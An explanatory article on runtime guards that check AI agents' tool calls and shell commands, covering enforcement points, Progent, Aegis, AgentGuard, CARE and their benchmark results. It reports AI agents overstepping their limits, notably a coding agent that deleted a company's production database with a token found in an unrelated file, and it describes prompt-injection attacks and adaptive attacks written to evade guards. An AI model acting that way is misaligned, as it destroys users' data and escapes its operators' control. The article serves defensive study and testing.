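# Runtime guards on AI agents' tool calls and commands: how they work, how they combine with application self-protection, and how they are tested

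## How AI agents act on a computer, and where a guard can stand

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing actions, receiving their results and choosing again. Its actions on a computer include editing files, running shell commands and sending requests to other services. A runtime guard is software that checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it. A tool guard checks the requests an agent makes to its tools, and a command guard checks a shell command before the shell receives it. Runtime application self-protection (RASP) puts the checks inside a running program, where they can use the program's state.

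A typical incident that guards are meant to prevent happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the company's production database with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted it. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting some cloud storage, using an API token (a digital key that lets software act on a service) that it had found in an unrelated file. The storage belonged to the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. Customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect a car.

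Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's request carried a valid token, so Railway's API honored it as it would a request from a deployment script. The token had the broadest access Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account. Railway's web dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API ran them at once. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and now delays API deletions by 48 hours as well.

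### The path of one action

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of AI models and traditional software. Much of that software is the harness, the program that builds the model's context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenClaw are harnesses.

Suppose a user asks an agent to change a configuration file. The harness assembles the model's context from the request, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever has happened so far. The model responds with text that includes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments (here, a file-reading tool and a path). Nothing on the computer has changed yet. The harness then dispatches the call by looking up the tool and running its code.

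Where that code runs matters a good deal for guards. Some tools, such as Claude Code's file-editing tools, are functions inside the harness's own process. For a shell command, the harness starts a new process. Other tools run in a tool server, a separate program that the harness usually contacts over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In each case, the program has to make a system call to have any lasting effect, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, then writes the file or opens the network connection. The output returns to the harness, which adds it to the context, and the model chooses its next action. Even this small job takes at least two passes through the loop, one to read the file and one to write it.

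Kim and colleagues distinguish retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. Retrieval tools can be dangerous too, because they bring outside text into the model's context, and the model may act on instructions in that text.

### Four places for a guard

An enforcement point is a place an action must pass through for a guard to check it. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, separates the enforcement point from the "policy decision point", the component that decides whether to allow the action. Code at the enforcement point sends a description of the proposed call to the decision point, which returns allow or deny, and the code applies that decision. The same rules can therefore serve several enforcement points, which differ in which actions reach them and how much the guard can learn about those actions.

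A guard can sit in front of the tool servers as a gateway, where it receives each request with its tool name and full arguments. But Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a harness can also start tool servers as local child processes, and agent code can open network connections directly. Those actions never reach the gateway. The PocketOS deletion used a direct connection, which Abdelwahab reproduces as a command-line web request to Railway's API. Railway has its own tool server with a fixed set of tools, but a gateway in front of that server would have had nothing to inspect. Some operators also put a proxy on the agent's network path. In Shaw's system, the proxy can read a request's destination and the top-level fields of its body, which in the PocketOS case would have included the instruction to delete.

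A guard placed where the harness dispatches tool calls receives calls of every kind, including shell commands, along with context such as the user's request. Many harnesses offer a hook here, a point where added code runs before or after an operation and may stop it. If Cursor dispatched the PocketOS request as an ordinary shell call, a guard at this point would have had the full text of the command, including the deletion. But the guard may miss what happens after dispatch. It can approve a command that runs a test suite without knowing what the test scripts will do, and a background process can keep working long after the call that started it has returned.

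A guard inside the process wraps the function that performs the action. Shaw's in-process wrapper has access to every argument and the tool's definition, but not the network destination. RASP also runs inside the process and hooks the program's own operations. These checks generally cover only that process, so a child program needs its own hooks.

A guard in the kernel is the hardest to bypass, because nearly everything an agent does to files, processes and the network passes through it. But it also has the least information about what those actions mean. Toyoda and colleagues note that kernel events include file paths, network endpoints and process history, but no tool name or session, and that they are mixed with activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. A guard with only this information would have recorded the PocketOS deletion as a connection to Railway, the same as a harmless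 status query.

Shaw used Oathpost, Shaw's own system, to test how much a guard's position affects its decisions. The study sent the same cases through an in-process wrapper, an MCP gateway, a network proxy and a harness hook. Wherever one of the other three could carry a case, its decision matched the wrapper's, in all 1,865 comparisons per run. The exception was a defect in which the hook never consulted the decision point, in five of 1,360 generated cases. When a guard has no usable decision, it refuses the action if it is set to fail closed. If it is set to fail open, it lets the action proceed and raises an alert or counts the missing decision. Oathpost fails open by default, which keeps work moving but means that a broken guard can look much like a permissive one. On one laptop, the median decision took 39.5 milliseconds in the wrapper and 91.8 at the gateway.

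### Why agents take dangerous actions

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The cases it cites from Anthropic's internal incident log are all examples of overeager behavior, in which the agent works toward the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. One agent misread an instruction and deleted git branches on a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's authentication token to an internal compute cluster.

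In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by treating a shared resource as a test resource. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect the agent by planting instructions in content it will retrieve, such as a web page or document. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote at the time of its 4.6 models that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for such behavior.

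The PocketOS deletion looks like overeager behavior combined with an honest mistake. The agent used a key it happened to find, and it apparently mistook live storage for part of the test environment. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause because, as Live Science notes, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation.

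Anthropic's answer to all four is to block the action, but the cause still affects what information a guard needs and how it should be tested. Overeager actions look like reasonable problem-solving, and often the only thing wrong with them is that the user never authorized them. A guard that can't see the user's request can't tell these from authorized actions. In testing, good results against overeager agents are little evidence of how a guard will handle prompt injection, or the reverse, because an attacker can write an injection with the guard in mind, while an overeager agent usually isn't trying to defeat it.

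### Prompt rules, guards and sandboxes

Crane said PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project configuration. The harness adds such rules to the model's context as text but does not enforce them. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the harness enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md (a project's file of standing instructions) shape what the model tries to do without changing what the harness allows. The model may therefore produce a tool call that breaks a rule in its prompt, and the prompt cannot block that call.

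A guard acts after the model has chosen an action. When Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks an action, the harness returns the denial to the model as a tool result, and the model can look for a safer approach. Prompt rules are still worth writing because they can reduce the number of bad calls that reach the guard.

A sandbox, which is sometimes confused with a guard, is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Someone sets the limits in advance, and the operating system enforces them however the command is written, which is an advantage over guards that match text. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule on shell commands covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

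However, a sandbox does not distinguish good uses of an allowed resource from bad ones. If PocketOS's agent had needed Railway for its work, a sandbox that allowed connections to Railway would also have allowed the deletion. A guard that reads the request can make that distinction. Sandboxes also need upkeep. In Anthropic's experience, each new capability has to be configured, and tasks that require network or host access break the isolation. The traditional alternative is to ask a person before each action, but Claude Code users accept 93% of those prompts. That figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, but it is consistent with Anthropic's concern that people stop paying attention.

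A sandbox can also have gaps in coverage. In Claude Code, it applies to shell commands and the processes they start, while the built-in file tools run inside the harness, where permission rules control them. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont describes these as two paths to the same files and cautions that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic recommends using permissions and sandboxing together.

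### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a test for mechanisms like these for more than fifty years. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. It addressed the threat of a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write programs to subvert the system. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

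The panel set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it, and any program allowed to skip it becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise there is no basis for believing that it works. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. Most of its code ran in a state that suspended the hardware's memory checks, so the system did not always invoke them. Counting GCOS III itself as the monitor did not help, because with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze and test completely. The requirements appear almost word for word in a current US government security control, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces.

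Guards for agents have trouble with all three requirements. A gateway that agent code can bypass fails on invocation. A guard whose settings sit in a file the agent can edit is open to tampering, which is why Claude Code's automatic reviewer has a default rule against agents modifying their own permission configuration. Size is a problem for guards that use a language model as the judge, because a person can read and check a short list of rules but not a model's weights.

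Anderson was also skeptical of "tiger teams," groups that test a system by trying to break in. A team that gets in reveals flaws, but if it fails, the system's security is still unknown. The same caution applies to every test score for a guard.

### Measures, and how to read them together

Several of these scores sound alike but count different things. In the table, an action path is a route from the model's decision to an effect on the computer or network.

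| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Path coverage | Share of action paths, or of executed actions, that cross the guard's enforcement point |
| Technique coverage | Share of a fixed list of attack techniques that the guard detects in a test |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless actions that the guard blocks |
| False negative rate | Share of dangerous actions put to the guard that it lets through |
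| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that achieve their harmful effect |
| Utility | How much of the legitimate task the agent completes |

Toyoda and colleagues stress that a "checked" action is one whose channel crosses an enforcement point, whether or not the guard decides correctly. A guard can also judge every action it receives correctly while other actions that it should check never reach it.

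An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions. Sixty of them cross the guard's enforcement point, and the guard blocks 90% of those. It stops 54. Its developer can truthfully report a false negative rate of 10%, yet 46 of the 100 actions take effect, 40 of which the guard never received. In general:

share stopped = share of dangerous actions that cross the enforcement point × (1 − false negative rate)

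Perfect decisions would raise the total only from 54 to 60, while extending coverage to 90% of dangerous actions, without improving the decisions, would raise it to 81. Coverage here has to be measured as a share of dangerous actions. A guard on nine of 15 action paths covers 60% of the paths, but it may receive far fewer than 60% of the dangerous actions if most of them take the other six.

Now suppose the same agent also takes 10,000 harmless actions, 6,000 of which cross the enforcement point, and the guard wrongly blocks 2% of those. The guard then blocks 120 harmless actions and 54 dangerous ones. Because most of what agents do is harmless, even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the guard's blocks are errors.

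Attack success rate depends on the model as well as the guard. If an attacker plants 100 injections and the model follows 20, each with one dangerous action, a guard that stops 54% of such actions leaves about nine successes. A model that follows only five injections would leave five successes with no guard. To measure the guard's effect, a tester has to run the same model with and without it.

Utility needs the same comparison, because a guard that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero and leaves the agent useless. One also can't infer utility from the false positive rate. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a wrongly blocked action typically leads to a single retry, and Anthropic reports that the agent usually then finds another way to do the job. If each wrong block ended the session instead, the same false positive rate would keep the agent from finishing many long tasks.

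## Progent: rules over tool names and arguments

Progent uses fixed rules to decide whether to allow an agent's tool calls. A language model can help write the rules, but no model helps decide on a call, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) based Progent on the principle of least privilege, under which an agent may make only the tool calls its task requires. They designed it to defend against prompt injection, and they assume that the user is honest and that an attacker may control anything the agent reads through its tools.

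### How Progent evaluates a call

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet the rule's conditions. A condition can compare a number with a limit, check whether a value is in a list, or match text against a pattern, and a rule can combine several conditions.

When the agent calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks them in order against the call's arguments, starting with the forbid rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome, so a forbid rule overrides any allow rule that also matches. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call, so the agent can't use a tool that the policy doesn't mention.

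Each rule also has a fallback, which determines what Progent does after denying a tool call: end the run, ask the user, or return an error message in place of the tool's result. By default, Progent returns the error message, which includes the reason for the denial and an instruction to try other tools or arguments and continue with the user's task.

Developers can build Progent into an agent as a library, which takes a few lines of code. Users can instead run it as a proxy in front of the agent's tool servers without changing the agent's code. Like any gateway, the proxy can't check calls to tools built into the harness, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

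### An email agent with three rules

Shi and colleagues illustrate the system with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. Once the agent has found the email and looked up the user's Slack handle, "alice", the policy contains three rules besides the one that permitted the search:

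| Effect | Tool | Condition on arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | read_emails | recent = 20 |
| Allow | get_slack_info | none |
| Allow | send_slack_msg | to = alice |

The agent reads the 20 most recent emails. One contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Suppose the agent obeys and calls send_email with the attacker's address and the contents of the inbox. No rule covers send_email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then calls send_slack_msg with "alice" as the recipient and the summary as the body. This call matches the last rule, and the user gets the summary.

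Progent blocked the call because the task didn't require it. It did not have to detect that the injected text was an attack, so rewording the injection would not change the result.

The example has no forbid rules, but suppose the policy also forbade Slack messages containing a card number. A message to alice containing one would match both the allow rule and the forbid rule. Progent would block it because the forbid rule comes first.

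### Who writes the rules, and how they change

People can write rules that hold for every task, such as a company's restrictions on customer data. Progent evaluates these first, and a task's own rules cannot allow a call that these general rules forbid. Nobody can write rules by hand for every request a user might make, so Progent has a language model write each task's rules from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. At this stage the agent hasn't read anything from outside, so an attacker has had no chance to influence the rules.

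The initial policy is often too restrictive. In the email example, it allows only the search because the request doesn't mention Slack. Progent therefore lets the model propose changes as the task proceeds. After a tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the call's result. It receives the result and drafts a new policy only if it decides that an update might be needed. The result may contain an injection, so Progent can't assume the draft is safe.

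It checks the draft with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Write A(P) for the set of all calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that P′ allows nothing that P blocks. The solver searches for a counterexample, a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, the new policy takes effect automatically. If there is one, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes a great many permissions. In the example, adding the Slack tools was an expansion. Restricting Slack messages to alice was a narrowing. If the injection had fooled the model into adding send_email, that would have been another expansion.

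Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals. Security therefore depends heavily on the approver. The legitimate request for Slack access and the malicious request for send_email both originate in the text of an email, and the solver classifies both as expansions, so the approver has to tell them apart. Progent can deny all expansions, accept all of them, accept them for chosen tools, or ask a person. In the paper's tests, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would face far fewer prompts than under a system that asks before every action.

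### Results on AgentDojo

The main test of Progent uses AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting also has a list of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. In each case, the benchmark plants an injection in data the agent is likely to read. Ordinary code then checks the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language-model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

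Shi and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining utility, both with and without attacks. They left out two attack goals in the travel tasks that only steer the agent toward a different legitimate hotel, which they consider outside the guard's scope. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

These headline figures come from a configuration that approved every expansion automatically, a worst case meant to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore played no part in the 1.0% attack success rate, which reflects how well the model wrote and updated the rules. Freezing the initial policy for the whole task gave 2.5%. Denying all expansions did slightly better than approving them, and having a security-conscious person review each policy reduced attack success to zero.

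*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently measured how much Progent reduces utility, using five models on three of AgentDojo's four settings. It tested both the benchmark's standard injection text and an adaptive attack, in which another model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only its record of success against the guarded agent. Each cell gives the rate without Progent and then with it.

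| Agent model | Utility, no attack | Attack success, standard | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 63.2% | 58.6% → 8.2% | 52.4% → 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% → 73.7% | 6.9% → 1.8% | 8.7% → 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% → 57.9% | 50.4% → 1.5% | 34.7% → 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% → 78.9% | 22.6% → 2.8% | 16.5% → 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% → 63.2% | 0.3% → 0.0% | 1.8% → 0.5% |

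Progent protects against attacks, but it also lowers utility by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely followed the injections even without Progent, so adding it lowered utility by seven points to prevent attacks that succeeded less than 2% of the time.

Researchers still use AgentDojo widely. *SecOPD* (2026) evaluates a defense on a later version with 949 cases. But AgentDojo also has well-known weaknesses. *AgentDojo* itself warned against testing with a fixed set of attacks and invited others to add new ones, yet Ma and colleagues find that most defenses have been tested only against the injections that came with it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that an injection can overwrite information the user's task depends on, such as the contents of a bill the agent is supposed to pay, so the agent fails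 the task even if it resists the attack.

Perhaps the most serious criticism of Progent comes from Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*. They count only six of the 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A guard can do well on the other 91 by holding the agent to what the request implies. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require replanning, and the material the agent reads includes helpful instructions as well as malicious ones. On these tasks, with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but utility fell from 53.3% (32 tasks completed) to 6.7% (four tasks). Li and colleagues attribute the lost utility to the larger number of tools, which made it hard for the model to give each one the right permissions. Its errors accumulated until the policy blocked almost everything useful.

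### Attacks written with the guard in mind

A fixed benchmark measures resistance to attacks written before the guard existed. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that this method has misled the field before. Most of twelve published defenses had reported attack success near zero, but when attackers later adapted to them, most of the twelve let through more than 90% of attacks. Those defenses mostly tried to detect malicious text or train the model to ignore it. Narisetty and colleagues asked whether a guard with fixed rules would do better.

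They ran Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was the agent and also wrote the policy. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings (banking, Slack and workspace) with every attacker goal, and repeated the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack used a single template to target the component that updates the policy, which is the only part of Progent that relies on a language model. As in the main tests by Shi and colleagues, the configuration allowed policy expansions.

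Progent remained effective against the adaptive attack. Average attack success was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it under the standard attack, and 2.6% with it under the adaptive one. Shi and colleagues had also found only marginal increases in attack success when they tried three adaptive attacks of their own.

The Progent paper suggests that the rate may have dropped from 4.2% to 2.6% because the new wording, written to look harmless to the policy model, also made the injection less compelling to the agent. The drop therefore shouldn't be read as a sign that Progent is especially good against attackers who know about it. The counts are also small. On Slack, the rates work out to 13 successes in 120 attempts under the standard attack and five under the adaptive one. On banking, successes rose from four in 216 to eight. The workspace setting contributed nothing to the comparison because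 the agent ignored every injection there even without a guard.

One template also covers very little of what an attacker could try. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks optimized with access to the model's weights, or attacks that reach their goal using only calls the policy already permits. They say the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to attack than detectors, but doesn't establish it.

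The adaptive test by Ma and colleagues is stronger evidence because it searched for a working injection separately for each attack target. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a classifier that filters injected text, from zero to 28.0%. Against Progent, the rate barely changed, from 8.2% to 7.7%. This difference makes sense because new wording can get an injection past a filter that looks for instructions, but the attacker's tool call still has to fit Progent's rules. However, the attacker did not know which guard the agent had, and the test allowed only six rounds of rewriting.

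### Aegis and AgentGuard

Two systems from 2026 also check tool calls before they run, but they use different information. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes its system, Aegis, as a firewall for agents. Aegis mainly looks for dangerous content. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including nested ones, and compares it with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as SQL injection and access to sensitive files. It then applies any policies the operator has set, and allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review.

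Yuan and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a suite they assembled and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay on a local installation was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a model can take to respond.

Like a software test, a curated suite of this size confirms that the patterns catch the techniques they were meant for, and a failure would have revealed a bug. It can't measure the false negative rate in actual use. Even if the 48 attacks had been drawn at random from everything attackers do, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. But Yuan and colleagues derived the attacks from documented techniques, the kind that pattern lists are designed to catch, and they say that Aegis may miss new variants. An injected bank transfer with a valid account number and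 a plausible amount might not match any of the patterns.

The 1.2% false positive rate has a similar problem. All six false positives were legitimate SQL queries that used "OR" in their search conditions, which resembles a common form of SQL injection. An agent that mostly runs such queries would have a much higher rate, and one that only reads files might have no false positives.

AgentGuard (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Progent, but its rules can also use information beyond the call itself, such as the agent's identity, role and trust level, the address a call would contact, and earlier calls in the session. A central server applies the rules and can also consult a language model or send the call to a person. The paper compares AgentGuard with Progent, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and other systems, but only by their features. It reports no attack success or false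 positive rates, so there is no evidence yet on whether the extra information leads to better decisions.

### Harmful calls that the rules permit, and the cost of writing rules

The main objection to guards like Progent is that a permitted call can still do harm. The Slack rule in the email example fixes the recipient but accepts any text, so an injection could still distort the summary the user reads. To pay a bill, an agent has to take the account number from the bill. If that number is false, a rule that the policy model derives from the same bill will accept it. Narisetty and colleagues observe that Progent checks argument values but doesn't track where they came from. The problem gets worse with more powerful tools, especially a shell, where the argument is itself a program.

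Calls that are each acceptable can also cause harm in combination. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes an agent that reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool passes inspection because neither both reads sensitive data and sends data out, but together they could publish the records. A Progent policy can restrict the GitHub call once the agent has read the database, but only if the policy model proposes that restriction. AgentGuard's rules can refer to the earlier call directly, though someone still has to anticipate the combination.

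Shi and colleagues reply that least privilege cannot stop these attacks. They exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires, such as tricking an agent into favoring one valid product over another, and attacks that only change the agent's text. They present Progent as one layer among several, and their results with Claude Sonnet 4, which already resists injection, support this. Progent reduced attack success on that model from 6.8% to 0.5%. They describe the guard's scope fairly, but that scope leaves users with the least protection on open-ended tasks, where the necessary permissions are broadest.

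The other part of the objection is that good rules are hard to produce. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Shi and colleagues instead have a model write most of the rules and ask a person only about expansions. This works well on AgentDojo, but the collapse in utility on AgentDyn's tasks suggests that it doesn't yet work where agents have many tools and long tasks, which is also where writing rules by hand would be hardest. The approach also takes more computing time. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues, the guarded agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

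*NOMOS* (2026) uses a model to compile rules ahead of time from a one-page policy that people write in ordinary language for each setting. This takes fewer model calls than producing new rules for every request. For AgentDojo's Slack and workspace settings, the model produced only four rules each. Someone still has to check the output, since several compiled rules departed from the clauses they were supposed to implement.

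## CARE: checking shell commands before they run

Progent can restrict who receives a Slack message because the recipient is a separate argument. A shell tool usually has one argument that matters, the command, and that string can run several operations in a row, pass the output of one to another, or start a second shell.

The shell also rewrites a command's text before running it. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) describes this process, called word expansion, which replaces a tilde with the user's home directory, variables with their values and wildcards with the names of matching files. A program can easily end up with more or fewer arguments than the command's author intended. A misunderstanding of expansion caused a script for Steam, the video game service, to wipe hard drives.

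A command's effect also depends on the current directory. A command to delete `build` removes the folder of that name in whichever directory the shell is in. Claude Code treats changing directory within a project and checking a git repository's status as read-only, but it asks the user before running the two together. According to Anthropic, running git in a new directory can execute programs that the directory supplies.

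These complications affect approvals and refusals differently. Joshi (2026) explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that a guard that approves a command needs an exact reading of it, because any part it misreads will run anyway, while a guard that refuses commands needs a broad reading that catches whatever might be dangerous. One reading can't do both, so a safe arrangement uses an exact reading to approve and a broad one to refuse, and asks a person about everything in between. This causes more interruptions for odd but harmless commands. It is also hard to build, and Joshi reports that their own harness, Crewroom, does not yet work this way.

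### Pattern lists and the OpenClaw study

The simplest command guard compares the text of a command with a list of patterns. Claude Code's permission rules work this way, but Claude Code first parses the command and splits it at the operators that join operations. The whole command runs without a prompt only if every part has permission, and a deny rule applies if it matches any part. Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. Anthropic still calls patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments "fragile".

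*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much protection a pattern-based guard adds beyond what the model itself provides. The researchers ran 47 attack scenarios on the OpenClaw harness with each of six models, both with and without the guard. The scenarios ranged from extracting private keys to asking which account the agent was running under.

The guard lets known safe commands through. It checks the rest against simple rules about intent and 35 risk patterns, blocks high-risk tools outside a sandbox, and then assigns a risk level. Under the strict policy in these tests, a person must approve anything of medium risk or above. The defense rate in the table is the share of the 47 attacks that either the model or the guard stopped.

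| Model | Without the guard | With the guard | Additional attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the guard. Without the guard, 156 of 282 attempts across all six models got through. The guard stopped 18 of those, about 12%.

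The gains are also spread oddly across models. A pattern list should stop the same command whichever model wrote it. DeepSeek V3.2 let 39 attacks through, presumably including most of those that got past GPT 5.3 Codex. Yet the guard stopped only one attack for DeepSeek and eight for GPT. Shan and colleagues suggest that models with moderate defenses benefit most, but the guard stopped only two attacks for Qwen3 Max. Some of the difference may be chance, since GPT's response to at least one scenario varied between the two conditions.

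In three scenarios, the guard did little to stop attempts to read files outside the agent's workspace, and the average defense rate was 17%. The paths in these commands can look ordinary, and sometimes the only way to tell where a path leads is to check the file system.

Shan and colleagues left tests with human operators for future work, so the results don't show how many held commands a person would have approved. The results also don't include a false positive rate. HarnessSecurity-Bench measures attacks and useful work with guards on and off, so it shows more fully what command allowlists and denylists do.

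### How CARE scores a command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that also considers what a command does and which files it affects. CARE (Canonicalization, Attribution, and Resolution Engine) receives the command, the location of the workspace and the user's home directory, and it can follow links in the file system. It doesn't receive the user's request or the conversation, and it judges each command separately.

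CARE first converts the command into a standard form, undoing some of the quoting, wrapping and encoding that can hide what a command does. It works only on the text and never runs any part of the command. It then produces four scores between 0 and 1.

The first score rates the command's structure. A parser turns the command into a syntax tree, which separates program names, arguments, operators and redirections. Passing one command's output to an ordinary program scores 0.05, while passing it to one that will execute it scores 1. If CARE can't parse a command that contains high-risk terms, it blocks the command.

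CARE next scores the command's meaning. A lexicon sorts about 250 program names into nine risk classes, from read-only (0) to destructive (1), and certain options or targets raise the score. A program missing from the lexicon gets 0.35.

The path score depends on both the file and the kind of access. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10 and writing to it scores 0.70, so an agent can look up the operating system's version but can't quietly change a login script. Files that hold secrets score at least 0.85 either way, because reading them is enough to leak them. Anything in the workspace scores zero.

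The last score comes from 139 patterns for known attack techniques. Liu and colleagues weight each pattern by its provenance, meaning its source. Patterns based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques, get full weight. Those from GTFOBins, a list of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse, get 0.85, and those without a public source get 0.60. CARE has no evidence about where the command itself came from, such as whether it originated with the user or with a web page containing injected instructions.

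CARE combines the four scores as follows:

total = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it issues a warning and looks at the evidence again. It then blocks the command if it finds a strong match with a cataloged attack, a high-risk meaning, a write to a protected path or any access to a secret. It sends only the remaining warnings to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, along with the scores and the rules that matched. CARE instructs the model to answer "dangerous" when it is unsure.

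In one example from the paper, an agent copies a build folder to another server. The command scores 0.40 for meaning, 0.75 for pattern, and zero for path and structure. The total is 0.345, just below the threshold for an automatic block. The model classifies the transfer as safe, and CARE lets it proceed.

### A deletion in a build folder, with and without a variable

Suppose an agent working in a project's top folder deletes one old file with `rm build/app.o`. A pattern list that flags every deletion will block this command, and one that flags only deletions of system folders will allow it. The user could add an allow pattern such as `rm build/*`, but in Claude Code's rules the asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so the pattern would also match a command that deletes a second file somewhere else. Matching the command's text also doesn't show which folder `build` refers to.

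CARE resolves the path, finds that it is inside the workspace and gives it a path score of zero. If the lexicon classifies an ordinary deletion as a local write (0.15), the total score is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, and CARE allows the deletion.

CARE may, however, block `rm -rf build`, which clears the whole folder, because it counts forced recursive deletion as destructive. If the command gets the full meaning score of 1, its total is 0.30, which counts as a warning. The high meaning score then leads CARE to block the command without calling the model. The harmless location can't prevent this, because a safe path adds nothing to the total but doesn't reduce it.

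Now suppose the agent writes `rm "$TARGET"`, and the variable holds the same path, `build/app.o`. The pattern for all deletions still matches, but the patterns for particular folders don't, so the list can't be used to tell this deletion from a disastrous one. CARE can fill in the value if the same command sets it, but not if an earlier step did, because its inputs don't include the shell's variables. If it gives the unknown path no score, the total is again 0.045, and CARE allows the deletion wherever the variable points. Joshi's rule would send this command to a person, since a guard can't read it exactly.

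Static analysis, which works out what a program can do without running it, could help when the variable's value is set in a script. *Caruca* (2025) contrasts ShellCheck, which looks for common mistakes in a script's text, with Shseer, which analyzes the script's effects on the shell and on files, using symbols for unknown values. Analysis like Shseer's could in principle follow a target from the line that sets it to the line that deletes it. It requires a complete specification of every command involved, including when the command succeeds and how it changes the file system. Plain `rm`, for example, fails if its target is a directory.

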